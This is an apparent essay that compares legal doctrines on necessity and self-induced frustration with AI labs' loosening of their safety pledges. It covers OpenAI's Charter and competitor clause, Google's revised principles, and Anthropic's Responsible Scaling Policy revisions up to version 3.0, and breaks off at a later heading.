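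Roberto Ago, who proposed the first version of the article, raised a similar difficulty in 1980. He described a state that had followed an overly lax financial policy and now faced extreme danger, and asked whether it was fair to deny it any excuse.

West Germany's delegate at the United Nations gave another example the same year, based on the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The delegate imagined a similar tanker striking a newly discovered reef because the coastal state had not put out enough lights or warnings. He thought it would be unfair to forbid that state to bomb the wreck, unless the state had caused the danger deliberately or by fraud.

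Manton argues that, as a general rule, a state should lose the plea only if it intended the emergency or knew that its acts were virtually certain to produce it. Manton's example is Zimbabwe, where the government supported the people who invaded commercial farms. A tribunal found that the government was one of the main instigators of the emergency it later cited in its plea.

Manton argues partly from history. Before the Argentine awards, tribunals had hardly mentioned contribution. Early in the twentieth century, a commission accepted what amounted to a plea of necessity from Venezuela, although the danger came from Venezuela's own "grave error" in granting a French company rights over disputed territory. Among the classical writers, Pufendorf required the state to be free of fault, but Grotius and Vattel did not mention such a condition.

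Manton also doubts that a broad bar achieves its aim of stopping a state from profiting from its own wrong, since the state is usually the chief victim of its own emergency, as Argentina was. The bar may not deter bad policy either, because the officials who make the policy seldom suffer the consequences. This argument is weaker for a company, whose managers and shareholders may gain directly from the conduct that brought on the danger.

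The authority of Article 25 is also open to question. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, points out that when the International Court of Justice declared necessity part of customary law in 1997, it cited only the Commission's draft, and the Commission then cited the Court in support of the final article. This circularity is a reason not to treat the exact words of paragraph 2(b) as settled law, but it weakens the defence at least as much as the exception, so a state can't comfortably rely on Article 25 for its excuse while dismissing the rest of the article as unproven.

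The Commission responds to fears that the bar is too broad by requiring a "substantial" contribution, which should exclude small ones. That works only if tribunals distinguish substantial contributions from minor ones, and the *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals barely tried to.

Supporters of a strict rule also point to the danger of abuse. Germany pleaded necessity for occupying Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, and the *CMS* tribunal warned that under loose conditions any state could use the plea to escape its obligations. This danger is a good reason for strict conditions somewhere in the article, but a less convincing reason for a broad contribution bar, because a state must already show a grave and imminent peril and prove that it had no other way to avert it.

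The *Impregilo* majority's reply that intent is too hard to prove has more force against Manton, because a tribunal can rarely know what successive governments meant to do. Manton answers that it is no easier to decide which policies were "ill-conceived", particularly when the IMF had approved many of them.

Losing the plea also doesn't stop a state from protecting itself, which weakens the charge of unfairness. The careless coastal state can still bomb the wreck and save its beaches, but it must then answer to the ship's flag state for a breach. In such cases the bar mostly determines who pays for the rescue. Argentina, for example, kept its emergency measures, and the *CMS* tribunal said that it should take the crisis into account when setting compensation.

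If the purpose is to make states take care, the *Urbaser* test is better than either a literal bar or one limited to intent. A literal bar punishes some governments for results that nobody could have foreseen. A bar limited to intent would still let a government plead necessity after it saw the emergency coming and carried on anyway. However, few tribunals have adopted the *Urbaser* test, and the Commission's commentary does not require foresight. Under the test, a lab would lose the plea if it must have known, when it launched a product, that its rivals would respond by cutting their precautions. Its internal forecasts from before the launch would be better evidence of this than an economist's later estimate of how much it contributed to the race.

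## When does contract law call frustration self-induced?

English judges call frustration self-induced when the party pleading it could have prevented the event, or could still have performed the contract and chose not to. A sensible business decision can be enough, even without a breach of duty. This makes their rule stricter than the breach test in treaty law.

Frustration releases both sides from the contract, but if it is self-induced, the contract continues and the party that fails to perform must pay damages.

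### A fishing company short of licences

In the Privy Council's *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), the defendant had not caused the shortage of licences it complained of. Maritime National Fish was renting a steam trawler, the *St. Cuthbert*, from Ocean Trawlers for $590.97 a month. The boat could fish only with an otter trawl, a type of dragged net that Canadian law prohibited without a ministerial licence. The company operated five such boats and applied for licences in March 1933. The acting minister allowed it three and asked which boats it wanted to use. The company chose three boats other than the *St. Cuthbert*, told Ocean Trawlers that it could have the *St. Cuthbert* back, and claimed that the contract no longer bound it.

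The trial judge in Canada released the company from its contract, partly because he thought the company did not have to lay up another boat to make room for the *St. Cuthbert*. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard final appeals from Canada, held the company to the contract. The company could have got a licence for the *St. Cuthbert* by asking for one, so its own "act and election" had taken the boat out of use. Lord Wright, who gave the judgment, thought it "immaterial to speculate" why the company had preferred the other boats.

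The minister's decision left two boats without licences, and the company chose which two. Lord Wright treated that choice as the cause of the failure to perform. He also called it a "default", although nothing in the judgment suggests that the company broke a rule or chose foolishly. In this part of English law, "fault" and "default" can simply mean that a party was responsible for what happened.

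The choice must affect the outcome, however. Lord Wright discussed a First World War case in which the Admiralty had asked a firm for a ship. The firm named three and said which it would rather give up. Nobody had argued in the lower courts that this made the loss self-induced, and Lord Wright doubted that the Admiralty would follow an owner's preference. If the officials would have taken the same ship anyway, it is hard to say that the firm's preference caused the loss.

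A party also keeps the excuse if the change was forced on it. In his *Canary Wharf* judgment, Smith describes a Victorian landlord who promised a tenant that neither he nor later owners would build on the neighbouring land. A railway company then used statutory powers to take the land and build a station on it. The court excused the landlord because he had not parted with the land voluntarily. He could have made a buyer he chose promise not to build, but he could not impose any terms on the railway.

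An AI lab resembles the fishing company if it spends its computing power on products, then pleads that it has too little left for the safety research it pledged. A lab whose computers the government had seized would be more like the landlord.

The Canadian appeal judges had given a second reason for ruling against the company. It had renewed the rental in 1932, at a price 25 per cent lower, when both sides already knew about the licensing law. Since it had not asked for a clause to protect itself, the judges thought it had accepted the risk of being refused a licence. The Privy Council did not need to decide this point but did not express disagreement. Gibbs-Kneller's *Brexit Frustration* describes a similar distinction in later cases about trading licences. A party that promises outright to obtain a licence takes the risk of refusal, while one that promises only reasonable efforts may be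 free once it has made them.

### One barge and too many customers

Maritime National Fish could apparently have kept its promise without breaking another, but Wijsmuller, the carrier in the drilling-rig case, could not. As Bingham recounts, Wijsmuller had planned seven voyages for one of its two barges, *Super Servant Two*, and the rig was to travel on the last. The barge sank on the third voyage, in the Zaire River in January 1981. The other barge, *Super Servant One*, was already committed to two other contracts during the period when the rig was due to travel. About two weeks after the sinking, Wijsmuller told the rig's owner, Lauritzen, that neither barge would carry the rig.

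The Court of Appeal held that the sinking had not frustrated the contract, whether or not Wijsmuller's negligence had caused it.

Wijsmuller argued that negligence should defeat the plea only if it breached a legal duty owed to Lauritzen. This was close to the breach test. The contract required Wijsmuller to act as a good carrier, but Bingham held that this duty did not apply before the carriage began, and he refused to imply an earlier one. Wijsmuller could therefore, on its argument, have carelessly sunk its barge and still claimed release. The judges rejected such a narrow idea of fault. For Bingham, the "real question" was whether the party had "the means and opportunity to prevent" the event but had nevertheless caused or permitted it.

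That explains why a negligent carrier would lose, but a careful one would also lose, for the same reason as the fishing company. *Super Servant One* was still afloat and the contract allowed Wijsmuller to use it, but Wijsmuller chose to use the ship to keep its promises to other customers.

Critics, including the textbook writer Guenter Treitel, have objected that this treats a forced choice as a free one. Wijsmuller had expected to have two barges and did not choose to be left with one. Whichever customer it let down could have complained that it had chosen to serve someone else. Suppose that Nina, the driver in the village petrol shortage, had promised Monday lifts to two neighbours going in opposite directions, and that the shortage left her with enough fuel for one trip. Under the rule in this case, known as *The Super Servant Two*, the shortage would not excuse her for breaking her promise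 to the neighbour she left behind.

The rule can also make flexibility a disadvantage. If the contract had named only *Super Servant Two*, the accidental loss of that barge would probably have ended it, just as an accidental fire ended a contract to hire a music hall in an 1863 case. Wijsmuller could not rely on that excuse because it had kept the right to use a second barge.

The courts gave two main answers to this criticism. Hobhouse, the trial judge, reasoned that a promiser controls how many contracts it makes and should bear the risk of making too many. Smith likewise reads the appeal judgments as meaning that a company with two barges could have kept some spare capacity. Bingham also answered that frustration must end a contract automatically. The barge sank on 29 January, but Wijsmuller needed until mid-February to review its commitments and decide whose cargo to carry, so the contract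 would have ended through Wijsmuller's decision rather than automatically.

The argument about automatic termination is weaker than Hobhouse's answer. It follows from how English judges have defined frustration, and they could have let a party in Wijsmuller's position divide its remaining capacity among its customers. The American judge Richard Posner makes an argument that supports Hobhouse's answer, reprinted in *Frustration*, a chapter of a Canadian casebook (Devlin, 1999). He argues that courts should place an unpreventable risk on whichever party could insure against it more cheaply. Wijsmuller knew how full its schedule was and could have charged its customers for a reserve, while Lauritzen presumably knew much less about the other bookings.

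But in a reply in the same chapter, the contract scholar Michael Trebilcock thinks Posner's criteria often point to different parties, because the party that has to perform usually knows more about the chance of failure, while its customer knows more about what failure would cost. Here, Wijsmuller could better estimate the risk of being a barge short, but Lauritzen knew what a late rig would cost it. Trebilcock doubts that courts divide such risks much better than the parties do. He prefers literal enforcement in most cases, because parties then know when they need to negotiate an exception.

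Wijsmuller had negotiated a cancellation clause. Hobhouse held that it applied if the barge had sunk without negligence, and Lauritzen did not appeal against that ruling. If Wijsmuller had not been negligent, the clause would therefore have excused it, even though the general law did not. *The Construction of Force Majeure Clauses and Self-Induced Frustration*, a note by the contract scholar Ewan McKendrick, uses the case to illustrate how useful such a clause can be. A lab can similarly protect itself by writing a competitor clause into its pledge, but doing so tells its audience in advance how conditional the pledge is.

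Phang (1992), in *Frustration in English Law*, proposes making control the central idea of the doctrine. On his account, a party cannot rely on an event that was within its reasonable control. This explains the negligent sinking very well but the innocent sinking less well, because Wijsmuller controlled its schedule but could not have carried every cargo on its remaining barge. Phang looks to American law for a way to divide a shortage among customers.

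### Breaches and missed opportunities

A party that claims frustration may have breached the contract before the event it relies on. The judge must then decide how much of the change in circumstances resulted from the breach. Lord Denning did this in *The Eugenia*, a 1964 Court of Appeal case about the closure of the Suez Canal.

The Suez Canal was closed from November 1956 to April 1957, and ships between Asia and Europe had to go round Africa. Gibbs-Kneller describes how sellers who had agreed to pay for shipping claimed that the closure had frustrated their contracts. They lost because the longer route made the job more expensive but did not make it a different job.

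The *Eugenia*'s charterers had hired her for a trip from Genoa to India via the Black Sea. Their contract prohibited them from taking her into a dangerous area without the owners' consent. They let her enter the canal anyway as the fighting began, and the closure trapped her there. Denning held that the charterers could not claim frustration on the ground that she was trapped, because they had broken the contract by sending her in.

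As a fallback, the charterers argued that the canal's closure would have frustrated the contract even without their breach. If they had kept the ship out of the canal, as the contract required, it would have had to sail round the Cape of Good Hope because the canal was blocked. Denning was willing to consider this argument, but he compared the whole trip by the two routes, about 108 days through the canal and 138 round the Cape, and decided that the extra month did not make it a fundamentally different voyage.

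His approach is useful when a party has caused only part of a change. The charterers could still plead the closure of the canal, which they had not caused, but not the trapping of the ship. A party can rely on circumstances it would have faced anyway, but only if they are serious enough to end the contract on their own.

Denning's case involved a clear breach. In the European Medicines Agency's case, Smith had to consider what the agency and the EU could have done to soften the effects of Brexit, which neither had wanted. An EU regulation had ordered the agency to move from London to Amsterdam. Smith found that Brexit had not frustrated the agency's London lease, but added that if it had, the frustration would have been self-induced. His remarks on self-induced frustration are therefore only an alternative ground for the decision.

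The agency had argued that EU law would leave it unable to use or deal with its London offices after Brexit. Smith thought that if the agency lacked the necessary powers, the EU could have supplied them. The regulation dealt with the new headquarters but made no arrangements for winding down the old one. The draft withdrawal agreement did include such arrangements, which showed that they were possible.

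The agency objected that it was not responsible for what the EU's lawmakers did. Smith replied that the agency could not cite the regulation as the reason it had to leave while treating what the regulation left out as irrelevant. Smith went further than the earlier cases by holding the agency responsible for a choice made by the institutions above it. The fishing company had chosen its own licences, and Wijsmuller its own cargoes.

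The agency's lawyers also wanted Smith to ignore anything that had happened before the frustrating event, arguing that otherwise every case would require a long factual inquiry. Smith refused, giving the example of an Austrian who had rented a flat in an English seaside town before the First World War. When war broke out, the authorities barred him, as an enemy alien, from living there, although he could have applied for an exemption. If he could have obtained one but didn't, Smith would have counted that heavily against a plea of frustration.

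Smith considered "self-induced frustration" something of a misnomer. He used it for acts and omissions after the contract was made that closed off ways of reducing the frustrating event's effects. By that description, what a party did before making its promise does not count. Someone who hears a promise can take existing circumstances into account, including those the promiser has created, but cannot allow for what the promiser will do next.

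The choice test therefore requires a judge to look at a party's earlier choices as well as its final decision not to perform. If the party could still have performed after the event, its reasons for doing something else will not normally excuse it, even if they include promises to other people. If it could not have performed, it can blame the event only if it had not earlier given up a way of performing that was within its control.

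### Who has to prove fault?

In *Imperial Smelting Corporation, Ltd. v. Joseph Constantine Steamship Line, Ltd* (1941), a House of Lords case usually known as *Joseph Constantine*, an auxiliary boiler exploded on a chartered ship waiting to load at Port Pirie, Australia. Both sides agreed that the delay was long enough to defeat the purpose of the charter. The charterers claimed damages, and the shipowners pleaded frustration. The evidence did not show what had caused the explosion, so the result depended on whether the charterers had to prove that the shipowners were at fault or the shipowners had to prove that they were not.

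The Court of Appeal thought that the owners had to prove that they were not at fault. The House of Lords held instead that the charterers had to prove fault, so the owners were excused. Viscount Simon gave the example of a ship in convoy sunk by an enemy torpedo with everyone on board. Under the Court of Appeal's rule, the owners might have to prove that the dead crew had been keeping a proper lookout and hiding the ship's lights.

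A digest of a later case, *British Movietone News Limited v London and District Cinemas Limited*, reduces the decision to the maxim that whoever asserts something must prove it. The maxim is of limited help here because it doesn't settle what a party asserts when it pleads frustration. If that includes freedom from fault, the party should prove it, but if fault is an exception, the other side should prove fault. The House of Lords chose the second view, and Simon's torpedo example supports that choice better than the maxim does.

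The party pleading frustration must still prove that an event serious enough to frustrate the contract happened. In *Edwinton Commercial Corp v Tsavliris Russ Worldwide Salvage Towage* (2007), a salvage company claimed that its charter of a ship had ended when the Karachi port authorities refused to release the ship. The trial judge found that people in the salvage business knew that authorities might do this. He also considered that the company had at first tried to negotiate and could have gone to a Pakistani court. He concluded that the company had not proved frustration, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

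In that appeal, Lord Justice Rix warned against treating any one factor as automatically decisive. He wanted judges to consider the contract, its background, and what the parties expected and could still do, then check whether the result was just, since frustration can reverse the parties' agreed division of risk. Smith adopted this approach in 2019. The approach leaves some room for argument about a blameless choice, though Smith still treated the fishing and barge cases as good law.

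The burden of proof matters most when the causes are obscure. *Joseph Constantine* supports the *LG&E* arbitrators over Manton. The arbitrators left the investors to prove Argentina's contribution. But *Joseph Constantine* concerned a boiler explosion that nobody could explain, not a decision that a party could explain but would prefer not to. In a dispute about a lab's pledge, the lab would hold most of the evidence about what it expected when it launched a product, and the English burden of proof would let it benefit from keeping that evidence private.

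### Fault in America and control in the UNIDROIT Principles

American law uses the word "fault" where English judges talk about election and control. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, published by the American Law Institute in 1981, is not legislation, but courts often follow its summary of contract law. Section 261 releases a party if an event makes performance impracticable "without his fault" and both sides made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not happen. Under the official comment, fault can include deliberate wrongs, breach of contract and negligence.

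On its face, the American rule is more lenient than English law toward a party that made a reasonable choice. Wijsmuller was not necessarily at fault in the American sense when it gave its remaining barge to other customers. It would still have had to show that carrying the rig was impracticable, and under the comment, a party is expected to make reasonable efforts to overcome obstacles. Maritime National Fish would have struggled to meet that requirement, because it could have named a different trawler for a licence.

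American sales law also offers disappointed customers a partial solution. Under section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller that has lost part of its supply must divide what remains among its customers fairly and reasonably. If a farmer has promised 100 tonnes of grain to each of two mills but, through no fault of his own, harvests only 100 tonnes in total, he might deliver 50 to each. Phang recommends that English lawyers consider this kind of sharing, which he calls prorating. It works much better for grain than for barge transport, because carrying a drilling rig only half the distance would not help its owner.

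English and American law may differ less than their wording suggests. Phang reports Treitel's view that the American doctrine of impracticability is probably broader than the English one, but suspects that much of the contrast lies in how willing judges are to release parties from their contracts.

The *UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts* are model rules from an intergovernmental institute in Rome that parties from different countries can adopt for their contracts. Article 7.1.7 excuses a party that proves that an obstacle beyond its control stopped it from performing, that it could not reasonably have taken the obstacle into account when it made the contract, and that it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome the obstacle or its consequences. Because that party bears the burden of proof, the shipowners in *Joseph Constantine* might have lost under the Principles.

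The Principles have a separate rule, called hardship (Article 6.2.2), for a party that can still perform, but at a much higher cost. It requires an event that fundamentally altered the balance of the contract and that the disadvantaged party could not control, could not reasonably have allowed for and had not accepted as its risk. That party can then ask to renegotiate, but the request does not by itself entitle it to stop performing. If the talks fail, a court may end the contract or adapt it.

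A lab that says a race has made its pledge too burdensome to keep is closer to claiming hardship than frustration, because it can still pause. Under the Principles, it would have to raise the problem with the people it made the pledge to and keep the pledge in the meantime.

### Blocking a condition in one's own contract

The prevention doctrine deals with excuses already written into a contract. People often promise to do something only if a condition is met, as when someone agrees to buy a house if the bank approves a loan. If the buyer never sends the bank the documents it needs, the bank will not approve the loan, and under the contract's wording the buyer owes nothing. The doctrine stops the buyer from relying on that wording.

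Under section 245 of the *Restatement*, if a party's breach "contributes materially" to the failure of a condition on its own duty, the court excuses the condition and treats the duty as unconditional.

The party's conduct must be a breach, so this part of American law is closer to the breach test than to the English choice test. The duty doesn't have to be written in the contract, because American courts imply a duty of good faith and fair dealing into every contract, and this can require a party to cooperate in bringing the condition about. The house buyer may be in breach for ignoring the bank's letters even if the contract doesn't mention them. There is no breach if the contract permitted the conduct or if the other party had accepted the risk of it. For example, a buyer who was free to choose between two banks does not breach the contract by picking the one that later refuses.

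"Contributes materially" is a lower standard than sole cause. Under the official comment, the innocent party does not have to prove that the condition would have been met but for the breach. The party in breach can still avoid liability by proving that the condition would have failed anyway. For example, the buyer's silence made no difference if the bank had stopped lending to everyone before the buyer's documents were due. But the buyer loses if nobody can tell what the bank would have done, because the buyer has the burden of proof.

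Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the doctrine in *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE* (2021). Shortly before the pandemic closed much of the American economy, the private-equity firm Kohlberg agreed to buy DecoPac, a supplier of cake decorations to supermarkets, for $550 million through KCAKE, a company it had formed for the deal. The sellers could force KCAKE to complete the purchase only if its lenders' money was available, and KCAKE had promised to use reasonable best efforts to obtain that money on terms it had already agreed.

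DecoPac's sales fell sharply at first and then recovered. Kohlberg prepared a gloomy forecast for the company and used it to ask the lenders for better terms. The lenders refused. KCAKE then declined to complete the purchase, partly on the ground that it had no loan.

The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, found that the fall in sales did not entitle the buyer, KCAKE, to withdraw, and that KCAKE had not made the efforts it had promised. Because this breach had contributed materially to the lack of a loan, KCAKE could not use that lack as a defence. McCormick ordered it to complete the purchase, even though the pandemic was a real outside event that had frightened the buyer and troubled the lenders.

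KCAKE lost because it had promised to try to obtain the loan. If the contract had let it choose whether to approach lenders, the sellers would have found it much harder to show a breach. The same difficulty arises if a lab promises to pause only while its rivals show restraint, then launches a product that ends their restraint. Under the prevention doctrine, the lab would still have to pause only if the launch broke some duty that came with the promise, such as a duty not to undermine its rivals' restraint.

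## What did the labs promise, and when did they cite competition?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each loosened a public pledge while citing competition. The clearest case is Anthropic, which in February 2026 withdrew its pledge to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, saying it could not commit to such a standard alone. OpenAI cited other companies' spending when it proposed to change its corporate structure, and it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival built a dangerous system without comparable ones. Google mentioned a global competition for leadership when it announced that it was dropping its ban on AI weapons.

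Critics sometimes conflate these published pledges with remarks they remember lab staff making. The distinction matters because the legal tests all start from a duty that someone actually took on.

### OpenAI's Charter and the cost of competing

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders said it would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

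In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...". It therefore promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

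OpenAI wrote this in 2018, so it can hardly say later that it did not foresee a race. But the promise applies only when a rival shares OpenAI's values and is close to building AGI. OpenAI judges both conditions itself, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. If several labs are about equally advanced and distrust one another, a clause like this doesn't require any of them to stop competing.

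The Charter also contains a reason to keep competing. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, and that it expected to need substantial resources. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. In December 2024 it proposed a more conventional structure. It argued that major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, which showed how much its own mission would require, and that investors providing such sums wanted ordinary shares. After objections, it announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, and completed the restructuring that October.

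On this argument, rivals' spending determines how much OpenAI must spend to stay at the frontier, and OpenAI must stay there to carry out its mission. The first claim is plausible, but the second depends on which part of the Charter you read, because OpenAI had also promised to help another project build AGI if that project was careful and ahead.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned the non-profit mission for private gain. *Musk v. OpenAI* ended in May 2026 because he had brought his claims too late. No court decided whether OpenAI had breached its mission.

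### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI added a competitor clause, which lets it lower its requirements for one of these capabilities if another developer builds or releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards.

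It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition limits how far OpenAI can reduce its safeguards, but the limit depends on those of the least careful rival. If that rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be the more protective of the two. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as the rival's system makes the world more dangerous. OpenAI also doesn't have to consider why the rival rushed, so it could use the clause even if one of its own launches had provoked the rival's release.

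OpenAI wrote this clause to cover future events and did not claim in April 2025 that any rival had triggered it. If OpenAI later lowers its safeguards as the clause allows, it will need no excuse, and critics could object only that it chose a weak pledge.

### Google and competition between countries

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and anything that went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The list contained no exception for what competitors might do.

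In February 2025, Google replaced the principles with a version that had no such list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" amid complex geopolitics, and that democracies should lead it.

Hassabis and Manyika were writing about competition between countries. Such competition gives a lab a reason to work for its own side's armed forces, whereas a race between developers gives it a reason to hurry or take fewer precautions. They also presented the competition as background to the new principles as a whole and did not argue that it had made the old bans impossible to keep. Google's change is therefore a weaker example than Anthropic's of a lab asking to be released from a promise because of a race.

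### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of its early supporters say they understood from its staff that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, meaning it would build strong models for safety research but not release the strongest. They say people took jobs or decided whether to back the company based on that understanding. Anthropic's defenders reply that it never promised this.

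The published evidence of a promise is weaker than the recollections. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research on improving capabilities because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun to release it only once the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. The statement describes a policy and a motive but contains no promise about later models. In March 2024, Anthropic advertised Claude 3 Opus as better than its competitors on most common benchmarks.

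So the supporters may well have heard what they remember, and Anthropic may have benefited from letting them believe it, but nobody has a written promise to hold the company to. Anthropic's chief executive treated being ahead as a trade-off in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that a leading company has more power to pull other labs towards good safety practices, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record justified the strategy.

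### The pause pledge and its exceptions

Anthropic put its pause pledge in writing, unlike the supposed promise about the frontier. In September 2023, the company issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, included measures to stop people from stealing a model or using it to make biological weapons.

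When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready. It later dropped the word "implicitly". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels.

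Anthropic’s policy had an exception from the start, and the exception grew. A footnote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. In 2023 Anthropic said that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". It gave the example of a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, in a situation where AI could help with the defence. A rival that was only ahead or careless would not have met that description.

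The October 2024 version replaced the emergency clause with a broader one about competitors, in section 7.1.7. It applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was on track to pass one imminently, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, so it might lower its requirements. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own share, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

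This clause was looser in two respects than the one OpenAI adopted six months later. Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, and it did not have to remain more careful than that rival. The clause was stricter in requiring Anthropic to campaign for regulation. Neither clause took account of the lab's own part in bringing the rival to that point.

From October 2024, the pledge to pause was conditional. Williams and Freund say so, but add that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way.

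### A danger that "has not yet arisen"

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy rather than waiting until a rival met the conditions of the 2024 clause and then using that clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party does what makes sense on its own and the result is worse for everyone.

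The argument starts from the claim that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. The old policy required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models low whatever the others did. If Anthropic paused to build safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. A pause by one careful lab could therefore leave the world less safe. Whether that is true is a separate question from whether Anthropic had promised to pause anyway.

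Anthropic then admitted that this situation, in which one developer pauses and the others press on, "has not yet arisen", but said it was likely enough to be worth preparing for. It could not have arisen, however fierce the race already was, because nobody had paused. So Anthropic gave up the pledge because of what it expected to happen if it ever had to keep it, not because rivals had already made a pause pointless.

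Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, spoke to *TIME* in the present tense about competitors "blazing ahead." His remark is consistent with the policy, since rivals can be moving fast before anyone has tested what happens when one lab stops. But it sounds like a plea that circumstances have already changed, while the policy is closer to a prediction that they will change.

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other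 companies and governments to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to do so.

The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The third was that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for future models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

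That third reason explains why the pledge had become burdensome, but it cannot excuse Anthropic from keeping it. Anthropic had pledged to pause if the safeguards were not ready. If no company can build a safeguard, that condition is met, and a lab can always stop training. Only the argument about rivals explains why Anthropic thought it should not stop.

Williams and Freund report a further justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could bring costly safeguards or a pause, so staff had an incentive to find that it had not. Some evidence suggests that this problem was becoming urgent. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy updates page that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly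 difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case identifying the main risks of models pursuing their own goals and explaining how it had dealt with them. The new version replaced the threshold with a higher one and, according to Williams and Freund, dropped the commitment to write such a case. The timing looks convenient, although Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for all its stronger models and published one for Opus 4.6 that same day.

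### What is left of the pause

Version 3.0 divides the old duties into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, including keeping the ASL-3 protections it put in place in May 2025. The second contains the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic moved strong protection against theft by well-resourced attackers to the second list. It therefore gave up a duty that was not yet due, without weakening any existing safeguard.

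A conditional duty to delay remains in Appendix A, which covers three situations. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their level of safety and delay until it can. In the third, a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic must make a significant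 effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

In a close race with even one careless competitor, Anthropic has no clear lead and not every rival is careful. Neither of the first two situations applies, so the appendix requires no delay. People who worry about labs cutting corners usually have this kind of race in mind.

Williams and Freund say that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. They say it now begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

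The reversal matters most when the evidence is poor. A lab rarely knows exactly what its rivals have built or how well they protect it, and Anthropic says in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. If a lab cannot tell how careful its rivals are, the 2024 clause would have required it to keep its safeguards, while Appendix A imposes no duty to wait.

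If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because other developers would create much of that risk anyway, the new policy requires it to say so in a published Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must both approve.

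This is a better procedure than a single remark to a magazine. It requires Anthropic to describe the competition, but not to consider how much its own releases contributed to it, a question a court would ask about a self-induced change.

### From version 3.1 to the delays of November 2026

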